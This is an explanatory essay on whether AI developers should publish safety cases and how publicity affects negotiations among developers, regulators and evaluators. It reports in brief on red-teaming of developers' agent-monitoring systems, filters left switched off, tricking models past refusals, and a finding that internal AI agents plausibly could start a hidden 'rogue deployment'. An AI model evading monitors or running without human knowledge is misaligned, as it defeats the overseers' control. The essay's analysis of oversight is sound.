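# Publishing AI safety cases: effects on legitimacy and on negotiation

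## What a safety case is and which parts of it can be made public

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated context of use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and other machines that can kill people if they fail. Since about 2024, AI researchers, government institutes and some developers of the most capable AI systems have taken up the idea. A developer would write one before a major decision, such as whether to continue training a model or to release it. Private companies make most of these decisions, using evidence that outsiders cannot see. Publishing the argument might make people more willing to accept the decision, and might give them better reasons to accept it. It might also make companies and governments less willing to compromise, since concessions are harder to make in public.

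### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The claim, which the paper calls the "objective", defines what "safe enough" means. In the paper's sketch for a current model, the developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument breaks that claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results and reports from outside testers, supports the smaller claims. The context of use sets the conditions under which the case holds: who can access the model, with which safeguards running, and for how long. The sketched case includes a buffer for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. It expires once the model exceeds that buffer, and the developer must then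 write a new case.

The developer has the burden of proof, because the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The claim must also be about an outcome, so showing that the company followed a standard or ran the best available tests is not enough.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether this made anyone think through the safety of the whole system. The defence, aerospace and eventually self-driving car industries also adopted safety cases. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe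 they do, and critics have complained for years that they can produce false assurance.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI into four categories. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A more capable system needs a harder argument, for instance that its safeguards hold or that it will not use its abilities to do harm. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think the AI literature has adopted the name without much of the method. AI researchers mostly write about justifying a finished model at release, whereas an aircraft engine's approval depends on design choices throughout its development, with crash-free test flights as only one step. If they are right, a proper safety case for AI would contain far more to disclose or withhold, including design options the developer rejected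 and training methods it changed because of a hazard.

### Related documents, and who publishes them

AI companies publish several kinds of document that could easily be mistaken for a safety case. The most common is the safety framework, a developer's standing policy for assessing and managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, traces the idea to 2023 and counts twelve examples. Anthropic's framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI has two that overlap, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it wrote the second to meet Californian and European legal requirements. A framework covers all of a developer's models, and the developer can rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*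 (2026) records that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. A safety case therefore has to show both that the developer followed its framework and why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes the model's tests, safeguards and known problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish system cards. A card can contain a great deal of evidence without explaining whether or why that evidence shows the model is safe.

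A risk report gathers the evidence for and against serious risk at a developer, and need not argue for safety. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed in early 2026 to publishing one every three to six months. Each must contain facts, threat models, evidence, mitigations, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In practice, a risk report can closely resemble a safety case. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, the chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) consists of a core argument and eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. The difference is that a risk report can conclude that the risk is high and still fulfil its purpose. Researchers disagree about which form produces better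 reasoning.

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases under that name. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and gives guidelines for writing them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward, but not deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases as a working process, but this is not a promise to publish them. Under the September guidelines, internal oversight bodies can read the cases, auditors get enough access to check them, and the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Wallstreetcn).

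### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

For a developer, publishing a safety case can mean disclosing its conclusion, the reasons for that conclusion, the evidence supporting those reasons, or the deliberation that led to the decision.

Some safety cases conflate reasons with evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Readers of such a case can see the data but not why anyone thought it was sufficient.

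A company could publish its full reasons and evidence for a safety case without releasing the deliberation, which is the record of people disagreeing about it. OpenAI's guidelines, in 卜's account, require a colleague to write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders (a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist), each of whom can veto the training run. Giving outsiders the reasons and evidence is called transparency of rationale, and letting them see the deliberation is called transparency of process. The distinction matters later because most of the worry about posturing, meaning taking a tougher line than one thinks right because an audience is watching, concerns transparency of process.

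A safety case has four audiences: the public, regulators, outside reviewers and rivals. Rivals can read anything a developer publishes, and so can anyone who wants to misuse the model. Regulators and reviewers can read in confidence, so a company may keep a public version and a confidential one. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the publicly available summary of the safety and security framework that Europe's code of practice for AI models calls for. Anthropic let METR staff read the internal version of its August risk report and write about the misalignment chapter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

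### An example: help towards a biological weapon

Suppose a developer claims that a new model gives no serious help towards a biological weapon. On the scale in OpenAI's framework, the claim is that the model stays in Tier 1, where a model gives minimal advantage over public information or minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention.

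The argument is roughly that a novice who uses the model gets no further than one who uses the 2021 tools, that the tests drew out what the model can really do, and that enough margin remains for the improvements users will discover after release. The second claim is the weak one. OpenAI treats the result of any one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and it has sometimes counted a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

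The table shows one way of dividing up the material. It is an illustration, and no developer has adopted it as a rule.

| Layer | Open to everyone | For a regulator or reviewer, in confidence | Likely to stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model stays in Tier 1, in a named product with named safeguards | The same | Nothing |
| Reasons | Tier definitions, the steps of the argument, the size of the margin | Which stages of weapon-making the tests treat as hardest | Very little |
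| Evidence | Types of test, number and background of testers, summary scores, known gaps | Test questions, model answers, records of experts' attempts | Details so dangerous that a reviewer should read them only on site |
| Deliberation | Whether a colleague dissented, the gist of the dissent, the reply | The full dissent and the record of approvals | Legal advice, private messages |

The conclusion is easy to publish, but readers learn little from it without the definitions behind it. A finding of "no serious help" can still allow step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters, which is among the examples under Tier 1, and a reader would find that out only from the published definitions. Two companies could also announce the same conclusion and mean different things, because definitions of harm vary. OpenAI counts a risk as severe above 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage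 in a single incident, while the sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets the threshold at 1,000 deaths.

The evidence is harder to make public. The same sketch counts the evaluation script and the names of the consulted experts as part of the evidence, which is sensible for most systems. In a test about pathogens, though, the script contains the questions and perhaps the marking key, which together come close to a list of what a weapon-maker has to get right. The experts may also not want their names published.

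Once a model is too capable for this argument, the developer has to argue from safeguards instead, and the argument depends more on the context of use. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that for eleven months its bioweapon classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous exchanges, had not covered conversations with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company downgraded its February verdict. A claim that rests on filters holds only where the filters run, so public readers need to know where they run, but not how to get past them.

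### The usual grounds for withholding

In the biological example, the main reason to withhold information is the danger of misuse. Security is a related reason, because a precise account of how a monitoring system works and what it misses helps an intruder, and might help a model trying to evade it. Developers also withhold trade secrets, which include training methods, unreleased models and anything else a competitor would pay for. They withhold personal information about staff, testers and users, as well as privileged information, mainly confidential advice from lawyers.

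These grounds overlap, which causes much of the suspicion. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast AI development was moving inside Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his two reasons in full: the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and revealing them might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may well be sincere, but they justify exactly the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one influenced the decision.

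Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold information, and some agreements now exclude it. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, began a four-month assignment inside OpenAI in late 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo published those terms, and thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

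### Legitimacy, and the negotiations at stake

People who argue for publication often say that it makes decisions more legitimate. A decision is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it as rightfully made, and in the normative sense if it deserves that acceptance. A decision can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, a well-designed summary might win broad acceptance for a release that rests on a weak argument, while people might not accept a careful decision by a company they distrust. Experiments and surveys can measure acceptance, but not whether a decision deserves it, which depends on the quality of the reasoning and on who had a say.

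The other half of the question concerns negotiation, and several negotiations are already under way, including those between developers and the people who would regulate them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, which then leaked, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly answered a critic of the bill. thezvi follows that exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

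Developers also bargain with evaluators over access and what the evaluators may publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, partly to honour the White House Accord. The Accord is a voluntary pledge by AI companies that includes independent assessment of their safety controls. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, described auditors haggling with the company over small improvements in access and scope after its chief executive had already promised them employee-like access.

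Rival developers have begun to negotiate with one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) outlines a later proposal by OpenAI that all developers show adequate safeguards at shared thresholds before building anything more capable. The proposal leaves the exact threshold open. States may need to negotiate too. If two governments agreed to limit a kind of training, each would want proof that the other was complying, and parts of a safety case could provide it if military secrecy allowed.

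People disagree about how much of a safety case and its negotiation should be public. Advocates of full publication want developers to release their reasoning and evidence, because they think nobody can properly trust or correct a judgment they cannot inspect. Advocates of private negotiation expect an audience to punish compromise, so they would let the parties bargain privately and then publish the terms. A third group would publish the safety case with limited redactions, provided someone independent of the developer reads the redacted passages and confirms that the cuts are justified and do not mislead.

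## The case for publishing the reasoning and the evidence

Advocates of publication argue that a developer owes reasons to the people it puts at risk, that outsiders find mistakes insiders miss, that critics can hold a company to its claims only if they know what it claimed, and that governments and defenders need warning of what new models can do. Someone could accept any one of these arguments without the others, and each supports a different kind of disclosure.

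### Reasons owed to the people at risk

A company that builds a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. If this is acceptable only when the company could justify it to them, then the company owes them its reasons, because they cannot judge a justification they have not seen.

Immanuel Kant gave this idea its best-known form in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the actor could not make the principle behind it public. A company whose real policy was to release a model whenever the expected profit exceeded its private estimate of the harm to strangers would probably fail this test, because announcing the policy would provoke enough opposition to stop it.

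The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) sets out the test's limits. The test is hypothetical, so an actor can pass without publishing anything. Passing also proves little, partly because a sufficiently powerful actor can announce a bad policy and carry it out anyway. And the test applies to principles, not to every detail of an action. Police who announce the date of a raid on the mafia will catch nobody, but that does not make the raid unjust. Similarly, a developer cannot publish the prompts that beat its filters without weakening the filters, but it can publish its rule for withholding them. So Kant's test permits redaction but counts against secret redaction rules. However, Kant never settled how general the principle may be, and "We withhold sensitive material" would pass even though it could cover almost anything.

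Advocates therefore need a practical reason to move from hypothetical to actual publicity. The philosopher David Luban argues that the best way to get officials to write policies that could withstand publicity is to make publicity likely.

The political philosopher John Rawls held that people who use political power should justify it with reasons that one can reasonably expect all citizens, as free and equal, to endorse. One argument for this is that citizens have a strong interest in understanding and endorsing the justification for the constraints they live under. An AI company is not a government, so applying Rawls's view to it requires the further premise that a decision which could kill thousands of strangers is enough like an exercise of political power to need the same kind of justification. Anyone who sees a model release as ordinary commerce will reject that premise. For those who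 accept it, the company owes its reasons to the public, so a confidential report to a regulator is not enough.

Unlike Kant, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that some actions are right only if they stay secret, and that it might be best to keep this doctrine secret too. A developer could similarly reason that an honest statement of the risk would only cause panic. Luban replies that such reasoning requires leaders to know better than everyone else, and that the ways people become leaders don't guarantee that they do.

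### Mistakes that outsiders find

Publishing the reasoning and evidence also helps outsiders find errors. Developers make mistakes when they test models. People elsewhere know things the developers don't, and some of them will check the work if they can see it. Transformer's May 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem, but outside experts might have.

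That example is speculative, but there are firmer ones. Meta published cybersecurity tests of models that it described as running "without guardrails". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that those models still refused requests. A model that refuses part of a test can look less capable than it is. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer reviewed the biological tests that OpenAI had published for its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and did not know whether OpenAI could tell either.

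However, outsiders can also find mistakes in private. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research. No published document could have replaced that access. Publication adds readers whom the company would not have thought to invite, or would have preferred not to. The argument from error therefore supports publishing methods and results in detail, but it supports private access for reviewers at least as strongly.

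### Testing a model with and without its safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI want developers to report two sets of tests for dangerous capabilities. The "pre-mitigation" tests use a version of the model that refuses nothing, and the "post-mitigation" tests use the version customers get, with training to refuse dangerous requests and any filters on inputs and outputs.

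Reporting only one of the two results can mislead readers. If a developer reports only that the customer version refuses to help with chemical weapons, readers do not learn what an attacker could get by tricking the model into answering, retraining it through the developer's fine-tuning service, or stealing it. If the developer reports only that the unrestricted version lacks dangerous knowledge, readers do not learn whether the safeguards work, and the next model may need them. Bad results can also mislead on their own, because a model that answers dangerous questions freely may be harmless if it knows too little to help, and a model with dangerous knowledge may be safe to offer through a restricted service if its safeguards are good.

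Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to unrestricted versions, so they estimated each model's ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the public versions almost never refused to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

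| Model | Accuracy on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

On accuracy alone, o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o, but on compliance alone it looks no different from Claude and Gemini. Using both measures, with 60% as the highest acceptable accuracy, the researchers would require stronger safeguards before any release of GPT-4o. They would allow o1 through a restricted service if OpenAI kept the model itself secure, and they thought Claude and Gemini might be safe even for anyone to download. If the limit were 80%, all four might be fit for release. A reader who has the numbers can apply a different limit from the developer's. The numbers are rough, because there were only 39 open-ended questions and an AI system marked the answers, and the researchers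 say that the results are not definitive safety assessments.

In early 2025, few developers reported results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but did not say how often that version refused, and Google reported results only for the version with safeguards. The documentation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, contained no safety evaluation.

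A developer could object that a safety case needs only one sufficient argument. If the model cannot cause a catastrophe, whether it refuses to try hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues answer that evaluations should also guide strategy, for instance by showing whether safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. This seems right, but it concedes that one sound argument is enough for someone deciding whether to accept the present release. Results supporting a second argument mostly help people who are planning for the next one. The researchers also don't want everything made public. At a minimum, they want developers to announce whether a model crossed a given threshold, and to send the full methods and results in confidence to government institutes, which would publish summaries.

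### Holding a developer to what it said

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google had promised the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new public releases. Until Google published its results, as Transformer noted, outsiders could not tell whether it had done any safety testing. Critics could quote the promise because it was public, but it was loose enough for defenders to reply that it did not require the report to appear on the same day as the model.

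Accountability depends on how specific a claim is. According to Bowen and colleagues, Meta's entire public statement about weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Meta did not say which version it had tested or what would have counted as meaningful, so it is hard to see what finding could prove the statement false.

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, would give published claims legal force. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card when they deploy a model. Anthropic suggested applying these requirements only to companies with, for example, about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Lying about compliance would be illegal, partly so that existing whistleblower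 protections would cover employees who report false statements.

The proposal is modest. It allows companies to redact sensitive information without an independent check, and it punishes dishonesty but not bad judgment. A developer could fully comply by publishing a weak framework and following it faithfully. Anthropic describes the required framework as similar to its own policy, so the rule would have required little change from the company. But a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more dangerous. California and the European Union now both have laws that impose some disclosure duties.

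Publication could also help courts hold developers accountable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy makes it hard to establish who is liable when an AI system causes harm. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, and following common practice is no defence. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same logic, if one developer publishes an effective and cheap safeguard, others will find it harder to defend going without it. Kierans and colleagues believe that careful developers would benefit too, since good records reduce their exposure to lawsuits. The paper's main parallels give weaker support for publication, though. Makers of aviation software, for example, must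 document their work in detail, but for auditors at aviation authorities rather than for the public.

### Warning of what is coming

Developers learn what their models can do before anyone else, and defences take time to build. Transformer argues that biosecurity experts and officials should be told immediately if a model can explain new routes to biological weapons. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserves to hear about a capability closer to when a company notices it.

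On this argument, a system card published at release may come too late, because developers use powerful models internally first. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that at that stage thieves could steal a model, or staff or the model itself could misuse internal access. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to forecast what future models will be able to do.

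Of the four arguments, the argument from preparation gives the weakest support for publishing a whole safety case, because a warning does not have to include the evidence behind it and many of the people who most need the warning can receive it in confidence. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, because almost every organisation that runs software has to defend itself, and no confidential list could include them all.

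AI companies and outside evaluators publish more than they did in spring 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, and METR has published summaries of its own pre-deployment tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Some published work also covers unreleased models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One conclusion, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Outside checks are still slow. METR published its reviews of the automated research sections in Anthropic's February and August risk reports roughly two to three months after the reports came out.

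### O'Neill's objection

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) doubted that openness does much for trust. She argued that deception destroys trust and that secrecy often does no harm. Patients, for example, trust doctors who keep their confidences. Publishing more does not stop people from lying, and it can overwhelm readers with material they cannot sort. People who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". A developer could publish a three-hundred-page system card in which every sentence was true, and most readers would still not know whether the model was safe.

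O'Neill adds that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source, question whoever made it and test the answers. She also says that trust seems to have receded as transparency advanced. This second argument is weaker, because in the same lectures she doubts that trust has really fallen, since people who tell pollsters that they distrust institutions still drink the tap water and take the medicine.

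The argument from error holds up fairly well against this objection, because it requires only a few competent readers and no public trust. The analyst who read the o1-preview tests became less sure of OpenAI's conclusion, which was a useful result. Accountability may not require an expert public either. John Stuart Mill, defending open voting in 1861, thought that having to explain themselves improves people's conduct even when the audience is ill-informed, because they must decide in advance what they would say. O'Neill would expect some of them to prepare bland explanations. The objection is strongest against the justification argument, because a developer that owes people reasons they can examine has not given them any if they cannot judge what it publishes. Whether disclosure makes people more willing to accept a decision is a separate question for experiments to answer.

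Advocates can reply by asking for better disclosure instead of more. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, faced the same problem with research data and called its answer "intelligent openness", which requires data to be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group behind the idea, says that large-scale disclosure usually fails to achieve this, and that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10% of research funding. The Royal Society (2014) explained that data are assessable only if readers can judge the data's reliability and the competence of the people who produced them. O'Neill similarly thought that institutions should account for themselves to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it.

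For a safety case, this would mean stating how often the "low-refusal" model still refused, what test score would have changed the decision, and who ran the tests. METR took a step in this direction in June 2025 with *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it describes as covering areas for risk transparency and specific technical questions that a developer could answer. A list of outside questions fits O'Neill's account of trust better than a document the developer designs alone, because readers can see which questions the developer left unanswered. Most people will still depend on someone else to judge the answers, so they also need to be able to check the judges. METR, for instance, discloses that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that AI companies give it free usage and access to their models.

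## The case for private negotiation and a public result

The most famous call for open negotiation came from the American president Woodrow Wilson, who narrowed it within six months. In a speech on 8 January 1918 (Department of State, *List of Papers*), Wilson listed fourteen points for ending the First World War, the first of which was "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". He was responding to secret treaties among the Allies. In 1915 Britain, France and Russia had promised Italy Austrian territory if it joined the war, and in 1916 Britain and France had agreed how to divide much of the Ottoman Empire. The Bolsheviks found the texts after seizing power in Russia in November 1917 and published them, and soldiers learned that they had been fighting partly for agreements kept secret from them.

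Wilson's phrase contains two demands. An open covenant is an agreement whose terms are public. If it is also "openly arrived at", outsiders can follow the negotiation. In June 1918 the Senate rejected a proposal to discuss treaties in public, and Wilson wrote to the senators to explain what he had meant. According to *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), a cable report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*, he wanted governments to negotiate without undue publicity and publish each treaty once it was complete.

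AI safety negotiators who followed this advice would keep their offers, drafts and arguments private and publish the agreed terms. If rival developers agreed not to train models above a certain threshold without specific safeguards, the public would learn the threshold, the safeguards and who checks them, but not which company had asked for weaker terms.

### The closed talks at Paris

The Paris Peace Conference used closed sessions from its opening in January 1919. *Secret Diplomacy* (Reinsch, 1923) quotes the official defence of 17 January, which was that discussing differences in the press would inflame public opinion and make compromise impossible. This is still the main argument for negotiating in private.

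In his memoir *The Peace Negotiations*, Robert Lansing, Wilson's secretary of state, describes how fewer and fewer people made the decisions at the Paris Peace Conference. The leading powers first met as a Council of Ten, whose meetings were supposed to be secret. After some of its proceedings became public and caused complaints, the leaders of the four main powers began to meet on their own. The conference's open sessions were formalities that the participants had arranged beforehand. Lansing had reason to be critical, since Wilson forced him out of office in 1920, but historians give the same account of the two councils. This history suggests that half-open talks are unstable, because negotiators who fear publicity can move the real bargaining elsewhere. If regulators and developers had to publish the minutes of their meetings, they could similarly negotiate elsewhere, and the minutes would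 leave out the real bargaining.

### Bargaining hard to look skilled

The official defence at Paris assumed that an audience makes compromise harder. Economists and political scientists have since modelled why this might happen, but they disagree about what the negotiator is trying to prove.

*Career Concerns of Bargainers* (Fingleton and Raith, 2005) models a seller and a buyer who each hire an agent to bargain for them. Neither side knows the other's reservation price, which is the worst price the other would accept. Skilled agents are better at finding it out. The seller and the buyer cannot tell whether their own agents are skilled, and the agents want to look skilled to help their careers.

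A skilled agent for the seller asks a high price of a buyer who will pay it and a lower price of one who won't. An unskilled agent cannot tell these buyers apart, so he mixes aggressive and soft offers at random, hoping to pass for skilled. A seller who sees only the final outcome has little evidence of how her agent bargained, but if she watches the whole negotiation, each offer affects her opinion of him. Fingleton and Raith show that agents bargain more aggressively when they are watched, and that the outcome is less efficient. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, an earlier version of their paper, attributes the lost efficiency to a higher chance of delay or disagreement. The seller and the buyer may therefore both prefer not to watch their agents negotiate.

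Something similar could happen when a developer and an outside evaluator negotiate over access. The developer's executives do not know how little access the evaluator would accept. If they read every draft, their negotiator has a reason to refuse requests that the company could easily grant, because refusing looks shrewd to them.

The model has limits that matter for AI. It measures efficiency only for the buyer and the seller, and it assumes the deal affects nobody else. In the access negotiation, a quick agreement might suit both parties but leave the evaluator with too little access to find anything. The audience in the model cares only about getting a good price, whereas the audience for a safety decision wants to know whether the system is dangerous. Since the buyer and the seller always learn the outcome, the model offers no support for secret agreements.

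An audience can weaken its own negotiator's position. If constituents can call off the talks after a rejected offer, their negotiator may reject fewer offers for fear of losing the deal, which lets the other side demand more.

### Standing firm to look loyal

In *Polarization and Publicity* (2007), the political scientist David Stasavage considers representatives who know more than the public about which policy is better. Some want what the public wants and others are biased, and the public has to judge them by what they do. When the public is watching, a loyal representative may therefore ignore their own information and choose whatever a biased one would avoid, in order to appear loyal. Privacy lets loyal representatives use their information, but it also lets biased ones act on their bias.

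In an invented example of this trade-off, a government official is negotiating with a developer that wants to skip an extra month of tests before releasing a model. The official is equally likely to be loyal to the public or biased towards the developer. In 30% of cases the tests would add nothing and conceding is right, but only the official has seen the evidence and can tell. Standing firm in one of those cases harms the public by 5 points, and a loyal official counts that harm as their own. Being thought loyal is worth 10 points to any official, or proportionally less if the public is unsure. A biased official, who perhaps hopes for a job at the company, gains more than 10 points from conceding and so always concedes.

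When the public is watching, only loyal officials ever stand firm, so anyone who does gets the full 10. A loyal official who knows that conceding would be right therefore still does better by standing firm, gaining 10 and losing 5 for a net of 5. An official who concedes loses nothing but also gains nothing, because the public assumes that the official is biased.

It would not help if the public knew that loyal officials sometimes concede for good reasons. Out of 100 officials, the 50 biased ones would concede, and so would 15 of the 50 loyal ones (30%). An official who conceded would then have a 15 in 65 chance of being loyal, or about 23%. That reputation is worth 2.3, which is still less than 5. When watched, then, loyal officials always stand firm, and the expected cost per negotiation is:

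0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.75

Without an audience, loyal officials gain nothing from posing, so they concede when conceding is right, and the loss of 0.75 disappears. Biased officials also concede, including in the 70% of cases where conceding is wrong, and nobody learns which officials are biased.

Watching lets the public replace a biased official, though it does not stop that official from conceding this time. It exposes a biased official half the time, so its benefit exceeds the 0.75 loss it causes if each exposure is worth more than 1.5 to the public (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Suppose the public also loses 5 from a wrong concession. A biased official then does 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 of expected damage per negotiation, and putting a loyal official in charge of the next private negotiation would prevent all of it. With these numbers, private talks are better only if the public cannot act on what it learns or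 has another way to keep biased officials out.

The result also depends on how much the public already trusts officials. If 90 out of 100 are loyal, 27 loyal officials and 10 biased ones would concede, so an official who concedes is still about 73% likely to be loyal. That reputation is worth 7.3, which is more than the 5 from standing firm. Loyal officials can then concede in public without ending up worse off, provided the public understands that honest officials sometimes do. Posturing is a bigger problem where people distrust their representatives, even though those people have the strongest reason to want to watch.

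Wilson's compromise does not fully solve this problem. If the published result shows that the official conceded, loyal officials face the same pressure as if the public had watched the talks. Privacy protects them only if outsiders cannot tell from the result who conceded, perhaps because several officials voted or because the deal combines many concessions. The pressure also depends on the public not knowing whether a concession was justified, so publishing the reasons and evidence but not the deliberation might relieve it.

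The example assumes that people punish concessions, but whether they do is an empirical question. It also assumes that loyal officials care more about their reputation than about a mistake that causes a loss of 5. If the loss were more than 10, they would concede even if it made them look biased.

### Public promises as leverage

A negotiator can also use the audience deliberately. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, 2005) models negotiators who can tell their constituents before the talks what they intend to get. In the model, retreating from that promise hurts a negotiator with their own side, which is known as an audience cost. The other side knows this, so it has to offer more to make a deal acceptable.

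Suppose two developers are dividing 100 units of computing power under a joint limit, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Before the talks, each can publicly demand 60 units or say nothing. A developer that has demanded 60 loses half a unit for every unit it receives below 60. Assume the two choose the division that maximizes the product of their payoffs, a standard rule in bargaining theory from the mathematician John Nash.

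| | B says nothing | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A says nothing** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| **A demands 60** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |

If only A makes a demand, an even split would leave A with 45 after the penalty and B with 50. Multiplying these gives 2,250, less than the 2,400 from a 60-40 split, so A gets its 60. If both make the demand, they split the computing power evenly, and each loses 5 for having promised too much.

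A does better by making the demand whether B stays quiet (60 rather than 50) or makes its own demand (45 rather than 40). The same is true for B, so both demand 60 and end up with 45, when each would have had 50 if both had stayed quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leads to a worse result for both. Leventoğlu and Tarar find that it arises when the two sides face fairly similar penalties for backing down, and they argue that escaping it is a reason to negotiate in secret.

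The loss in the example is only a penalty, because each developer knows exactly how much the other would lose by backing down. Real negotiators can misjudge this and fail to reach an agreement. Privacy also helps only if it begins early enough, because moving to private talks does not undo a demand that one side has already made in public.

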